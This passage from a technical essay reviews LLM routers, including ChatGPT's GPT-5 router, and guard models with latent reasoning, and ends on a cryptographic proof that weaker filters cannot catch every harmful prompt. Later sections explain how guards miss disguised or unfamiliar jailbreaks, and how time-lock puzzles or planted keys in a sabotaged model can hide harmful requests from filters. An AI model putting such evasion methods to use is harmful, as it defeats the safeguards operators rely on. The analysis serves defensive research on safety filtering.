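These tasks suited the method. Each headline had only four possible labels, and Chen and colleagues needed labelled examples similar to the questions the system would later receive. A company with thousands of labelled headlines might do as well by training a small classifier to label new headlines directly.

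Few questions put to a chatbot come with a known answer, so *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) trained routers on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. From about 65,000 comparisons left after filtering, a router learned to estimate the probability that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's. It sent a request to the strong model if the estimate reached a threshold. The team also spent about $700 on some 120,000 more comparisons judged by GPT-4.

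With GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one, RouteLLM reports cutting costs by a factor of 3.66 on MT Bench (open-ended questions), 1.41 on MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) and 1.49 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). These savings are relative to a router that chooses at random, not to using GPT-4 for every question. On MT Bench, the best router needed GPT-4 for 13.4% of questions to reach the quality that random choice reached with 49%.

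That quality was also only halfway between the two models. On GSM8K, the halfway score was 75, which Ong and colleagues describe as 87% of GPT-4's 86. A halfway score of 75 implies that Mixtral alone would score about 64, or 74% of GPT-4's score.

Running the routers added at most 0.4% to the cost of using GPT-4. They also worked on MT Bench with two newer pairs of models without retraining. But when trained only on the Arena votes, all four did worse than random choice on GSM8K, and the best was barely better than random on MMLU. People in the Arena seldom ask exam questions, so the routers had few relevant examples to learn from.

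### Smaller savings on reasoning models

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested both methods, along with several newer ones, on ten difficult datasets covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and tool use. Its 13 models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's best model, but unlike GPT-4 it reasons before answering. FrugalGPT and RouteLLM chose between GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B, while Avengers-Pro could use all 13. Avengers-Pro sorts past questions into 64 groups by similarity and gives each new question to the model with the best record on its group, after allowing for price.

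| System | Average accuracy | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 55.7% | $6.93 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | $59.15 |
| GPT-5 alone | 66.0% | $125.60 |
| Avengers-Pro, cheaper setting | 66.2% | $87.34 |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111.26 |
| Avengers-Pro, more accurate setting | 68.6% | $123.62 |
| Perfect router | 85.7% | $23.04 |

Avengers-Pro had the best result, matching GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost with a setting close to the cheaper one in the table. FrugalGPT's large savings disappeared. Sending a random 44% of the questions to GPT-5 and the rest to Qwen would have cost the same as FrugalGPT and scored about 60.2%, slightly more than FrugalGPT. OpenRouter's commercial automatic router scored 24.7% below GPT-5, even though it could choose GPT-5.

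Even the 31.7% is probably optimistic, because Li and colleagues tried 101 settings and picked the cheapest one that matched GPT-5 on the test questions. The router was also trained on other questions from the same ten datasets. Several members of the team had built Avengers-Pro.

RouteLLM's lead over GPT-5 may be partly an error. On one dataset of open-ended instructions, another router scored 85% and Qwen alone scored 74%, even though the router chose Qwen nearly every time, judging by its costs. RouteLLM also scored higher on that dataset than either of its two models. Without that dataset, RouteLLM's lead shrinks from 1.7 points to about 0.7.

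However, the team had left out datasets that the models found easy, and routers save the most on easy requests. In *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's Azure router answered 68.1% of 8,400 questions correctly at a cost of $0.54 per thousand, while GPT-5 answered 74.0% correctly at $14.02 per thousand. The router trailed by less than two points on easy questions and nearly ten on hard ones. A company with mostly easy requests might accept the lower accuracy for a 26th of the price.

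Lu and colleagues found that most of their 12 routers sent too many requests to the strongest model. Two of the better ones cut costs by about 35% while losing less than 2% of their accuracy. The paper also lists GPT-5 as a router, but with the same score as the plain GPT-5 model, so the result probably doesn't measure the router in ChatGPT.

### Why the prompt is a poor guide to difficulty

A router often can't tell how hard a problem is without starting to solve it, which is the work it is supposed to avoid. For example, a programmer might paste in some code and ask "Why does this test fail?" The cause may be a misspelt name or a timing fault that appears once in a thousand runs, and the two requests can look almost identical.

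A question's topic is much easier to recognise than its difficulty, and routers seem to rely on topic. In tests by Li and colleagues, a rule that used the best model for each of the ten datasets scored 69.2%, more than any of the routers. A router that could tell hard questions from easy ones within a dataset should have beaten that rule.

Difficulty also depends on the model. A separate test with 20 small models included 410 questions that at most three of the models could answer. Two of the leading routers picked a model that answered correctly for only about a quarter of these questions. Choosing at random would have succeeded at most 15% of the time, so the routers had learned only a little about which model to pick.

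The wording of a question can affect which model a router chooses when it shouldn't. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 420 questions with new phrasing, unusual synonyms or typing errors, while keeping the meaning. Many routers often switched to a different model. The rewriting was deliberately extreme, so ordinary typing errors would probably cause fewer switches. A router that always chose the same model would pass this test perfectly, so consistency alone isn't enough.

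The perfect router's result in the table overstates the room for improvement because it counts a question as solved if any of the 13 models got it right, even by luck. If 13 models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 97.6% of the time. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) corrects its estimates for bias and still finds that an ideal router could match the best model at 85% lower cost, or make 54% fewer errors if cost didn't matter.

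Checking answers afterwards could reduce errors more than routing does. The same paper estimates that a free and perfect judge would cut errors by 66% with one round of attempts and by 82% with ten. If two models each have a 60% chance of solving a problem, a router that picks one of them can do no better than 60%, while a perfect judge that sees both answers gets 84% if their errors are unrelated. Real judges cost money and make mistakes, so these are upper limits. The potential gain can still make an answer cascade worth its extra delay when answers are easy to check, as with code that can be run against tests.

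### The router in ChatGPT

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each message. The router served hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. Before that, ChatGPT had a long, confusing menu of models, and most users didn't know which one suited their question.

According to OpenAI, the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on three signals from real use: when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. The first two signals can miss fast answers that are wrong, because users who don't notice the error have no reason to switch or complain. After users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of both models took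 over.

The router failed on the first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X the next day that the outage had lasted for part of the day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to adjust how the router chose between the two models. Because both models were called GPT-5, users saw a fault in the router as a fault in the model. Fortune (2025) reported that many people had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, and that many critics blamed the router for the disappointing launch.

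OpenAI had also removed the older models from ChatGPT without a transition period (Willison, 2025), so people who disliked the router's choices couldn't return to a model they trusted. Some suspected the company of using the router to send expensive requests to cheap models. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o, an older model with devoted users, for paying customers. It also added a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. The Decoder noted that users could now check which model had written an answer by hovering over the "Regenerate" button.

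The router brought reasoning to people who had never tried it. The Decoder reports that the share using reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. As a result, OpenAI had at least seven times as many free users on its more expensive models, and users waited longer for answers.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default. Gizmodo attributes the change to cost-cutting (*OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*), while The Decoder puts more weight on users' preference for quick answers. Both explanations fit the rule above. If many users care more about the wait than about a slightly better answer, reasoning helps them less and its delay matters more than one would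 expect from a benchmark.

OpenAI retired the original GPT-5 Instant and Thinking models from ChatGPT in February 2026, along with GPT-4o, under a plan reported in Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). By late 2026, the model a person got depended largely on their plan and which part of ChatGPT they used. TechRadar's *GPT-6 just exposed something confusing about ChatGPT* reported in September that GPT-6 was available in Work mode but not in ordinary Chat. Parvez (2026), in *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*, gave directions for Chat, Work and Codex, so Chat may have received the model at a different time. In October, Digital Matters' *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT* (2026) listed which GPT-6 model came with each plan.

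Users therefore again decide much of what OpenAI left to the router in 2025. It is less clear how much automatic switching remains for paying users.

### One model that sets its own effort

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it already planned to merge the fast and reasoning models into one. A single model can answer a simple question immediately and write out a long chain of reasoning for a hard one, without a separate router.

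Such a model can revise its decision partway through a task. It might start on the failing test, find no misspelt name and keep working, whereas a router has to decide before the code is examined. The model also keeps its cache, which would be lost in a switch to another model.

A large model that adjusts its own effort is still more expensive than a small one on easy requests. If it costs ten times as much per token, a 200-token answer costs ten times as much even when the large model does no reasoning. A router can avoid that expense by sending easy requests to the small model, so a company with many trivial requests may still want a router in front of the large one.

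*When to Reason* (2025) cites research showing that written-out reasoning mainly helps with mathematics and logic, does little for most other tasks and can make small models less accurate. In those cases q₂ − q₁ is zero or negative, so there would be no reason to use reasoning even if it were free.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) tested how much selective reasoning can reduce computation. Small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, judged which of two answers was better. A learned policy decided for each item whether to use the reasoning version of the model or the plain one. With about half the computation of always reasoning, it matched and often beat the accuracy of always reasoning. Turning reasoning on at random for the same share of items gave, as expected, an accuracy between those of always and never reasoning. The test items resembled the training data, as they also did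 when RouteLLM performed well.

This policy is a router between two versions of the same model, so it doesn't show that a model can judge its own need to reason. A model that sets its own effort has more information than the policy, but it may also stop early because it is confident in a wrong answer.

### Sensitive conversations

In September 2025 OpenAI began using its router for safety as well as for handling difficult requests. When a conversation touched on a sensitive or emotional topic, ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations, even if the user had chosen another model.

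OpenAI expected its reasoning models to help because they consider its safety policies before responding. Someone in distress may also reveal it gradually, through remarks that seem harmless on their own, and a model that reviews the conversation before replying is more likely to connect them. A wait of several seconds also matters less in such a conversation than for a question about the weather.

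Many users were angry that another model was answering some of their messages, especially those who used GPT-4o, which they had persuaded OpenAI to bring back only weeks earlier. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged the "strong reactions" and said that the switch was temporary, that the system decided separately for each message, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

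Part of the problem was that ChatGPT users had to ask which model was answering, because they might otherwise notice only a change in tone. Claude Fable 5 shows a notice when another model answers. A sudden change of tone can be upsetting in an emotional conversation, so a false alarm can upset someone who was never at risk. Some people prefer the model they chose, so the usual defence of routing, that a mistake merely gives the user a better model than necessary, doesn't apply to them.

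The published evidence supports better training more clearly than routing. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Both figures came from OpenAI's own automated graders. The figures compare two versions of a model, so they don't measure how often the router recognised distress or switched people needlessly.

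In a release note of October 3, OpenAI said that, after further training, the fast GPT-5 Instant handled signs of acute distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. The router would therefore now send messages with such signs to GPT-5 Instant instead of the reasoning model, so that people got an answer sooner.

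## Guard models that try to keep the benefit of reasoning without its delay

Some open guard models, which anyone can download and run alongside a chatbot, reason in writing. They are usually more accurate than older guards but too slow to run on every message. In 2026 several teams tried to train the reasoning into a faster guard, an approach similar to OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5 Instant. Another option is to keep a fast guard unchanged and pass only the hard cases to a better one.

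### Llama Guard, GuardReasoner and the F1 score

Meta's Llama Guard models read a request or a response and output a verdict of three or four tokens. GuardReasoner, a guard model from 2025, first writes a rationale of about 270 tokens. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 took 29 milliseconds per item and GuardReasoner took 792.

Most guard papers report accuracy as an F1 score, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss-safeguard on public data:

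F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests, and a guard catches 80 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 20 of the harmless ones. Its precision and recall are both 80%, so its F1 is 80%. A guard that flagged everything would have 100% recall but 10% precision, for an F1 of 18%. But F1 depends on the share of harmful requests in the test, and if that share were 97%, flagging everything would score 98.5%.

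Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 68.8% at detecting harmful requests, and GuardReasoner had 81.0%. Reasoning doesn't explain all of that gap, because Qwen3Guard, a newer guard from Alibaba that writes no rationale, scored 83.7% in 64 milliseconds. That score uses the looser of two ways to turn its labels into verdicts. Qwen3Guard did a little worse than GuardReasoner at detecting harmful responses.

### How a model reasons without writing

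When a language model writes, it uses its last layer of activations (its hidden state) to choose one token, then takes that token as its next input. In latent reasoning, the model skips the token and takes the hidden state itself as its next input, and it can repeat this several times before it outputs a verdict. A hidden state can carry far more information than a single token, so a few of these steps might replace a few hundred tokens of text.

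A model has to learn to work this way. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained their guard, CoLaGuard, in stages:

1. The model learns to write a rationale and then the verdict, using the 127,000 examples that GuardReasoner's creators had collected.
2. The researchers delete the first step of each rationale and put one latent step in its place. Training scores the model only on the text that remains and the verdict, so the latent step is useful only if it helps with those.
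3. They delete another written step at each later stage, up to six. About 80% of the rationales have no more than six steps.
4. A last stage removes any text left over from longer rationales, and the model goes from six latent steps straight to the verdict.

Feeding a hidden state back in causes a problem, because the model originally learned to read embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and hidden states look different. Sai and colleagues therefore mix the two:

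next input = α × h + (1 − α) × e

Here h is the hidden state and e is the average embedding of the most likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. They lowered α from 1 to 0.6 during training. The average F1 across their ten tests was 83.8% with the mixing and 81.8% without it.

CoLaGuard saves time because it needs far fewer latent steps than GuardReasoner needs tokens. GuardReasoner took 4,408 milliseconds to output 289 tokens, and Llama Guard 3 took 111 milliseconds to output fewer than four. That is about 15 milliseconds per token, plus 55 for reading the input. CoLaGuard takes six latent steps and outputs about 13 tokens. If a latent step takes as long as a token, the total should be about 340 milliseconds. The measured time was 342, so a latent step is apparently no faster than a token. More than half of CoLaGuard's time is spent writing out the verdicts.

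### CoLaGuard, REALGUARD and LR-GUARD

REALGUARD feeds hidden states back in the same way, but the number of steps varies. After each step, it computes the probability that its reasoning is finished, and it stops when this passes 0.7 or after six steps. The number of steps only roughly matches the difficulty of the input. On an easy test where one step was enough, the 3-billion-parameter version took about four on average.

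*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-GUARD, a guard model that replaces written reasoning with 32 learned placeholder tokens and processes them in a single pass along with the prompt. Its teacher, a guard called ARBITER, writes the best case that a prompt is safe, the best case that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. In LR-GUARD, eight placeholders replace each case and 16 replace the comparison. Training pushes the hidden states at each group of placeholders towards those the teacher had while writing the corresponding text.

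The table compares each 8-billion-parameter guard with the guard that writes out its reasoning. Delays are in milliseconds per item.

| Guard | Latent steps | Delay, written reasoning | Delay, latent reasoning | F1, written reasoning | F1, latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLaGuard (May 2026) | 6 | 4,408 | 342 | 83.77% | 83.78% |
| REALGUARD (August 2026) | 1.6 on average | 792 | 57 | 80.98% | 82.82% |
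| LR-GUARD (October 2026) | 32 at once | 9,821 | 505 | 89.10% | 88.87% |

The figures can only be compared within a row, because the tests and conditions differ between rows. CoLaGuard's F1 is an average over requests and responses, REALGUARD's is for requests, and LR-GUARD's is for prompts from one dataset. Liu and colleagues timed CoLaGuard at 59 milliseconds rather than 342.

Such differences arise partly because graphics chips work most efficiently on many items at once. Liu and colleagues processed eight items at a time and reported the time per item. If they divided the batch's time by eight, each user would wait about 455 milliseconds for REALGUARD's verdict. LR-GUARD's time falls from 505 milliseconds for a single prompt to 61 per prompt in a batch of 50, but the whole batch takes about three seconds. Per-item times from batches are useful for estimating how much computing a guard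 needs, but they understate how long users wait.

LR-GUARD's 505 milliseconds also includes listing the words that made a prompt unsafe. If it outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", it needs 70.

Two of the three guards kept nearly all of the accuracy of written reasoning, and the third, REALGUARD, improved on it. Its recall on requests was slightly lower than GuardReasoner's (88.3% against 89.6%), so the gain in F1 seems to come from fewer false alarms.

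The latent steps seem to add two or three points. When Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner to give its verdict without any reasoning, its F1 on requests was 81.6%, compared with 81.0% for the original and 83.6% for the matching REALGUARD run. When Sai and colleagues ran CoLaGuard without its latent steps, its average fell from 83.8% to 80.9%, still well above Llama Guard 3's 75.6%. Most of the advantage over Llama Guard remains without the steps, perhaps because both guards had learned from written rationales earlier in their training.

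Disguised prompts are harder for guard models that drop the written reasoning. On a set of adversarial prompts, GuardReasoner scored 93.6%, REALGUARD 92.6% and CoLaGuard 88.2%. Among the 1-billion-parameter versions, the smallest, the gap between GuardReasoner and REALGUARD was almost three points. Dropping the written reasoning lowers scores more on these prompts than it does on average, which matters to an operator worried mainly about attackers.

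LR-GUARD caught 96.7% of the jailbreaks in one large set but did less well on unfamiliar data. The version trained on the WildGuardMix dataset wrongly flagged 6% of that dataset's safe prompts and 40% of those in another dataset, AEGIS2.0. This may be because the two datasets define "safe" differently, but an operator's own policy will also differ from both.

### What auditors lose

Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, a latent guard produces no written rationale for a moderator to check, only lists of numbers. Sai and colleagues acknowledge that CoLaGuard may inherit biases from the rationales it was trained on, and that hidden reasoning could make those biases harder to detect.

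REALGUARD and LR-GUARD can produce an explanation on request. LR-GUARD keeps its stored results for the prompt and the placeholders, then switches on a second set of trained weights that turns those results into text like the teacher's. This text does not affect the verdict. Generating it brings the total time to 2.8 seconds, less than a third of the teacher's time.

One annotator compared 100 of these reconstructions with the teacher's originals. All three parts kept their meaning in 72 cases. The reconstructed comparison supported LR-GUARD's verdict in 85 cases, but in the other 15 an auditor would have read an argument that didn't support it.

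Training rewards the reconstruction for resembling what the teacher wrote, so it could score well without describing how LR-GUARD reached its verdict. Islam and colleagues tested whether the hidden states at the placeholders matter by swapping in states from other prompts. States from a prompt with the opposite label generally made the guard less confident of the right answer. This shows that the states influence the verdict, but not that they contain the argument in the reconstructed text.

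The evidence from REALGUARD is more worrying. The guard uses a separate small model to write explanations, which takes about 245 milliseconds. Another language model judged 87.7% of them acceptable, and people who checked 386 of these judgements agreed with nearly all of them. But when Liu and colleagues trained the small model on the conversation without the guard's hidden states, 83.8% of its explanations were still acceptable, so the conversation can evidently provide most of what an acceptable explanation needs. In one failure, REALGUARD passed a chatbot's answer that "digoxen" (apparently the heart drug digoxin) is not fatal, with an explanation that described the answer as factual.

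Written rationales are also imperfect records, since a model can write one reason and act on another. But a guard that writes its rationale first can at least use that text when it decides. The reconstructions are better for helping a reviewer examine a case than for proving why the guard decided as it did.

### A fast verdict on computer-use agents

Removing the written reasoning hurt performance much more in a test on agents. *HazardAuditor* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) presents a guard that reads the record of what an agent did on a computer, writes a short analysis and then gives a verdict. As with Claude Code's classifier, the verdict depends on the agent's actions, so a record counts as safe if the agent reads a planted instruction to steal passwords but ignores it.

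General-purpose guards do poorly at this. On a balanced test of records from four agents, where guessing would be right half the time, Llama Guard 3 was right 52% to 64% of the time, depending on the agent, while HazardAuditor was right 87% to 96% of the time.

To save time, Feng and colleagues froze HazardAuditor's 8-billion-parameter model and trained a tiny classifier, or "head", to give a verdict from the model's activations at the end of the input, before the model wrote anything. They compared the head with HazardAuditor on a separate set of records.

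| | Full guard | Fast head |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 3.14 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Unsafe records flagged | 88.7% | 97.6% |
| Safe records allowed | 88.1% | 41.1% |
| Macro-F1 | 88.1% | 69.6% |

Macro-F1 here is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding unsafe records and one for finding safe ones. The rates in the table imply that the fast head scores about 82% on unsafe records and 57% on safe ones. The other guard papers report only the score for harmful items, and by that measure the drop would be about 8 points instead of 18. That is still much larger than the two or three points CoLaGuard and REALGUARD gained from their latent steps.

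Some of the loss comes from the threshold. The fast head scores a random unsafe record higher than a random safe one 89% of the time. A higher threshold would allow more of the safe records, but also more of the unsafe ones.

Freezing the model probably explains much of the rest. HazardAuditor learned to reach its verdict by writing an analysis, and its training didn't require it to reach one before the first word. The head can't use a verdict that the model hasn't reached yet. CoLaGuard and REALGUARD instead changed the model itself until it could reach a verdict within a few steps. The head also reads activations at only one position, while Google's probes for Gemini read every token.

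The task must matter too, because a record can run to 16,000 tokens and be full of alarming text that the agent never acted on. A head that detects the alarming text but not what the agent did about it would flag many safe records, which is the pattern in the table. Separating these explanations would require training the whole model to answer directly on the same records, or giving it latent steps.

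Feng and colleagues consider the head suitable only for pre-screening, and even there it saves little time. If nearly all records are safe, it would escalate 59% of them, so the average delay would be 0.30 + 0.59 × 3.14, or about 2.15 seconds, a saving of less than a third.

### Choosing between a small guard and a large one

A better first stage would escalate only the cases where the larger model would change the result. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared two sizes of Llama Guard 3. On one test set, the version with 1 billion parameters had an F1 of 67.0%, and the version with 8 billion had 70.5%. The small version was wrong and the large one right in only 5.1% of cases. A perfect router that sent exactly those cases to the large guard would have an F1 of 81.0%, higher than the large guard alone, because it would keep the small guard's answer wherever only the small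 guard was right.

The usual approach is to escalate to the large guard when the small one is unsure. Lee and colleagues compared a rule of this kind, which escalates scores between about 0.11 and 0.89, with a router trained to predict when the small guard will fail and the large one will succeed. The router is a small network that takes the small guard's activations as input, so it adds little computation. Across six datasets, it identified those cases with an average F1 of 50%, compared with 35% for the rule.

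Three standard methods of calibrating the small guard's scores lowered the rule's F1 to between 17% and 29%. Part of the reason may be that Lee and colleagues kept the same cutoff after each correction, so a guard that had become less confident would escalate more cases needlessly. They also identify a more basic limit in that even a perfectly calibrated score measures only how likely the small guard is to be wrong, not whether the large guard would do better, so the rule can escalate questions that are hard for both, which only adds delay.

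With an F1 of 50%, the router still made many wrong choices, and the simple rule beat it on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. But Lee and colleagues report that using the router to choose between the two guards was about as accurate as using the large guard alone, and added less delay than any other way of choosing. Among jailbreaks, the router most often escalated persuasive arguments, which were also the attacks the small guard was least able to handle alone. It seldom escalated a well-known attack that appends machine-generated text, probably because the small guard was trained on many examples of it.

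Latent reasoning makes it harder for a cascade to save time. If an operator runs Llama Guard 3 on every item at 29 milliseconds and escalates a share e to GuardReasoner at 792 milliseconds, the average is 29 + 792e milliseconds. REALGUARD takes 57 milliseconds per item, so the cascade is faster only if it escalates less than 3.5% of the traffic. It would also still miss anything Llama Guard confidently but wrongly allowed.

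### GuardChain and confident errors

GuardChain, the system in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, is designed to classify most prompts on ordinary processors. It first checks for fixed text patterns. The remaining prompts go to LightGBM, a collection of decision trees that scores them using the frequencies of words and letter sequences. If the score falls between 0.35 and 0.65, the prompt goes to Mamba, a language model with 130 million parameters that runs on a graphics chip.

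The researchers tested these parts, and a fine-tuned version of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on jailbreaks from familiar sources. They also used prompts disguised with swapped letters, misspellings and invisible characters, and prompts from five sources held out of LightGBM's training. The held-out set had 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts, so the table gives separate counts for it instead of F1. The counts for the single models are calculated from the paper's rounded rates.

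| | Familiar prompts, F1 | Disguised prompts, F1 | Unfamiliar attacks caught | Unfamiliar harmless prompts flagged | Delay on familiar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 96.8% | 94.8% | 26% | about 3 of 100 | 49 ms |
| Mamba | 96.0% | 92.7% | 97.5% | about 41 of 100 | 24 ms |
| Gemma 2 | 97.4% | 68.7% | 66.5% | about 22 of 100 | 49 ms |
| GuardChain | 91.1% | 94.2% | 40% | 7 of 100 | 33 ms |

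On familiar prompts, GuardChain was less accurate than LightGBM or Mamba alone, and slower than Mamba. The pattern check caused most of the loss in accuracy. Putting it in front of LightGBM lowered F1 from 96.8% to 90.9%, because it classified about 18% of the prompts by itself and later stages could not correct its mistakes. The benefit was that only 1.9% of the prompts needed a graphics chip. At the researchers' prices, processing a million prompts cost $2.77 with LightGBM and $6.80 with Mamba.

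LightGBM handled disguised prompts far better than Gemma 2, but this result may overstate its advantage. The researchers list a separate decision threshold for LightGBM on disguised prompts, which suggests they tuned the threshold for those prompts.

LightGBM was confident as well as inaccurate on unfamiliar attacks. It judges a prompt by words and phrases it has learned to associate with attacks. An attack that contains few of them gets a low score, which can't be distinguished from the score of a harmless prompt. GuardChain escalated only 20% of the unfamiliar prompts. The paper counts 2,307 attacks, or 72%, as confident errors that never reached Mamba. But its own breakdown shows that Mamba caught 397 of these, so there were at most 1,910 confident errors, or 60%, which would still be most of the attacks.

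Calibrating the scores on familiar data doesn't prevent this, because scores can be accurate for prompts like those in the training data and badly wrong for new ones. The researchers calibrated another simple classifier, a support vector machine, and it caught only 27% of the unfamiliar attacks. Widening the band of escalated scores from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65 helped a little, raising F1 on the unfamiliar prompts from 47.8% to 57.3%.

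Mamba's success on these prompts is less impressive than it looks, because it flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless ones and may have been trained on data from the same sources. The researchers used the same trained Mamba for every test, including the familiar one, which draws on all nine sources. Training Gemma 2 on a mixture of all nine raised its F1 on the "unfamiliar" prompts from 79.5% to 99.7%.

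A learned router like SafeRoute's might catch some confident errors because it uses the small guard's activations as well as its score. But it learns from past failures, and Lee and colleagues warn that it depends heavily on how well its training data covers them. An operator can at least detect new kinds of attack that get through by sending a random sample of confidently allowed prompts to the second stage. In GuardChain's test, a 1% sample of the attacks that got through would have contained about 19.

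## The proof that a filter weaker than the model cannot catch everything

An operator can retrain a filter on the attacks it missed, but training can't fix every failure. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some language models respond to harmful prompts that a much weaker filter can't tell from harmless ones, however it is trained. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions that most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

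### What "impossible" means

The main theorem concerns a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the model. The filter's builders may send the model test prompts while they train the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights or activations. It must let nearly all harmless prompts through, because otherwise it could catch every harmful prompt by blocking all prompts. It must also run much faster than the model.

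Under these conditions, there is a model and a quick method of writing harmful prompts for it that together defeat every such filter. The filter's recall on these prompts is hardly higher than its false positive rate, so a filter that flags 0.1% of harmless prompts would catch about 0.1% of these harmful ones. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because both rates rise and fall together.

Ball and colleagues prove several related results. In the table, an "efficient" filter runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the cryptographic keys. This includes any filter an operator could practically run.

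| What the filter does | Assumption | Filters that fail | What the model is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model | Looks for hidden puzzles and solves them |
| Checks prompts | One-way functions exist | All efficient filters | Shares a secret key with the attacker |
| Checks prompts | Public-key encryption exists | All efficient filters | Has a public key, which the filter also knows |
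| Checks answers | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient filters, even those more powerful than the model | Writes answers whose harm takes a very long computation to detect |
| Rewrites prompts | Some watermark survives the filter's edits | Efficient filters limited to those edits | Reads hidden requests that survive the edits |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The two results that involve keys apply even to filters more powerful than the model, but they require someone to have planted a key in the model, so they describe sabotage more than ordinary misuse. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a company show that its model wrote a text. If a watermark can survive rewording, a hidden request can too, and a filter that rewords prompts instead of blocking them won't remove it.

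### Hiding a request behind a long computation

A time-lock puzzle is a way of locking a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. In the original version, from 1996, the maker multiplies two large prime numbers to get n and picks another number, r. To open the message, the solver needs

r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so adding more computers doesn't help. The maker knows the two primes and can take a shortcut. With n = 55, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. Someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can replace the exponent 1,024 with 24 and get the same answer in half the steps. For numbers of realistic size, the solver might need a trillion squarings and the maker only a few thousand multiplications.

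In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that the filter doesn't have time to solve, and disguises the result as the random variation found in ordinary writing. The filter therefore cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. The model has enough time, so it solves the puzzle and answers the request inside.

The filter fails because it can't take enough steps in sequence. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Greg Gluch, a co-author of the paper, that the limit applies to sequential steps, not total computation. A single pass through a network has a fixed number of sequential steps, however many parameters each step uses, while written reasoning adds another pass for every token. A very large classifier that gives a one-token verdict can therefore still take too few sequential steps.

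How weak the filter must be for the proof to apply depends on the puzzle. If the model can take t steps in sequence, the proof covers filters limited to roughly t^ε steps, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. For a model that takes a trillion steps, an ε of 0.5 covers only filters that take less than a millionth as many, and an ε of 0.9 covers those that take less than about a sixteenth as many. With either value, the theorem doesn't show that a filter taking half as many steps as the model must fail.

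### A model built to be fooled

The model in the proof is an honest model inside a malicious wrapper that searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle, which no ordinary chatbot does. Hidden prompts for this model take about as long to write as innocent ones. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the theorem doesn't show that any deployed model is open to the attack. It doesn't establish that such prompts exist for Claude or Gemini, let alone that they are common or easy to find.

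Ball and colleagues have a good reason to think one artificial model is enough for their proof. A regulator who requires a filter on a company's secret model can't look inside it, so the filter has to work for any model. A single counterexample proves that no such filter exists. The argument is weaker for a company that trained the model itself and has no reason to suspect that it contains a hidden puzzle solver.

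They also point to a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had seemed contrived until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. One example picked with hindsight doesn't show how often flaws that seem contrived get exploited.

A later attack by other researchers is better evidence that real attackers can exploit a gap in computing power between a filter and a model. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, reports that this attack borrowed the time-lock idea and worked on production models from Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral. But there is no proof that weaker filters can't recognise this attack, so an operator might be able to train one that does.

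### Probes, answer checks and cascades

The theorems don't cover activation probes, because a probe reads the model's internal states. A hidden request, like one written in cipher, may show up there once the model decodes it. A probe that reads only the prompt, like Google DeepMind's, may run too early to catch this. Anthropic's has a better chance because it keeps running as Claude writes. Neither is certain to work, and someone who builds a malicious model could also try to disguise its activations.

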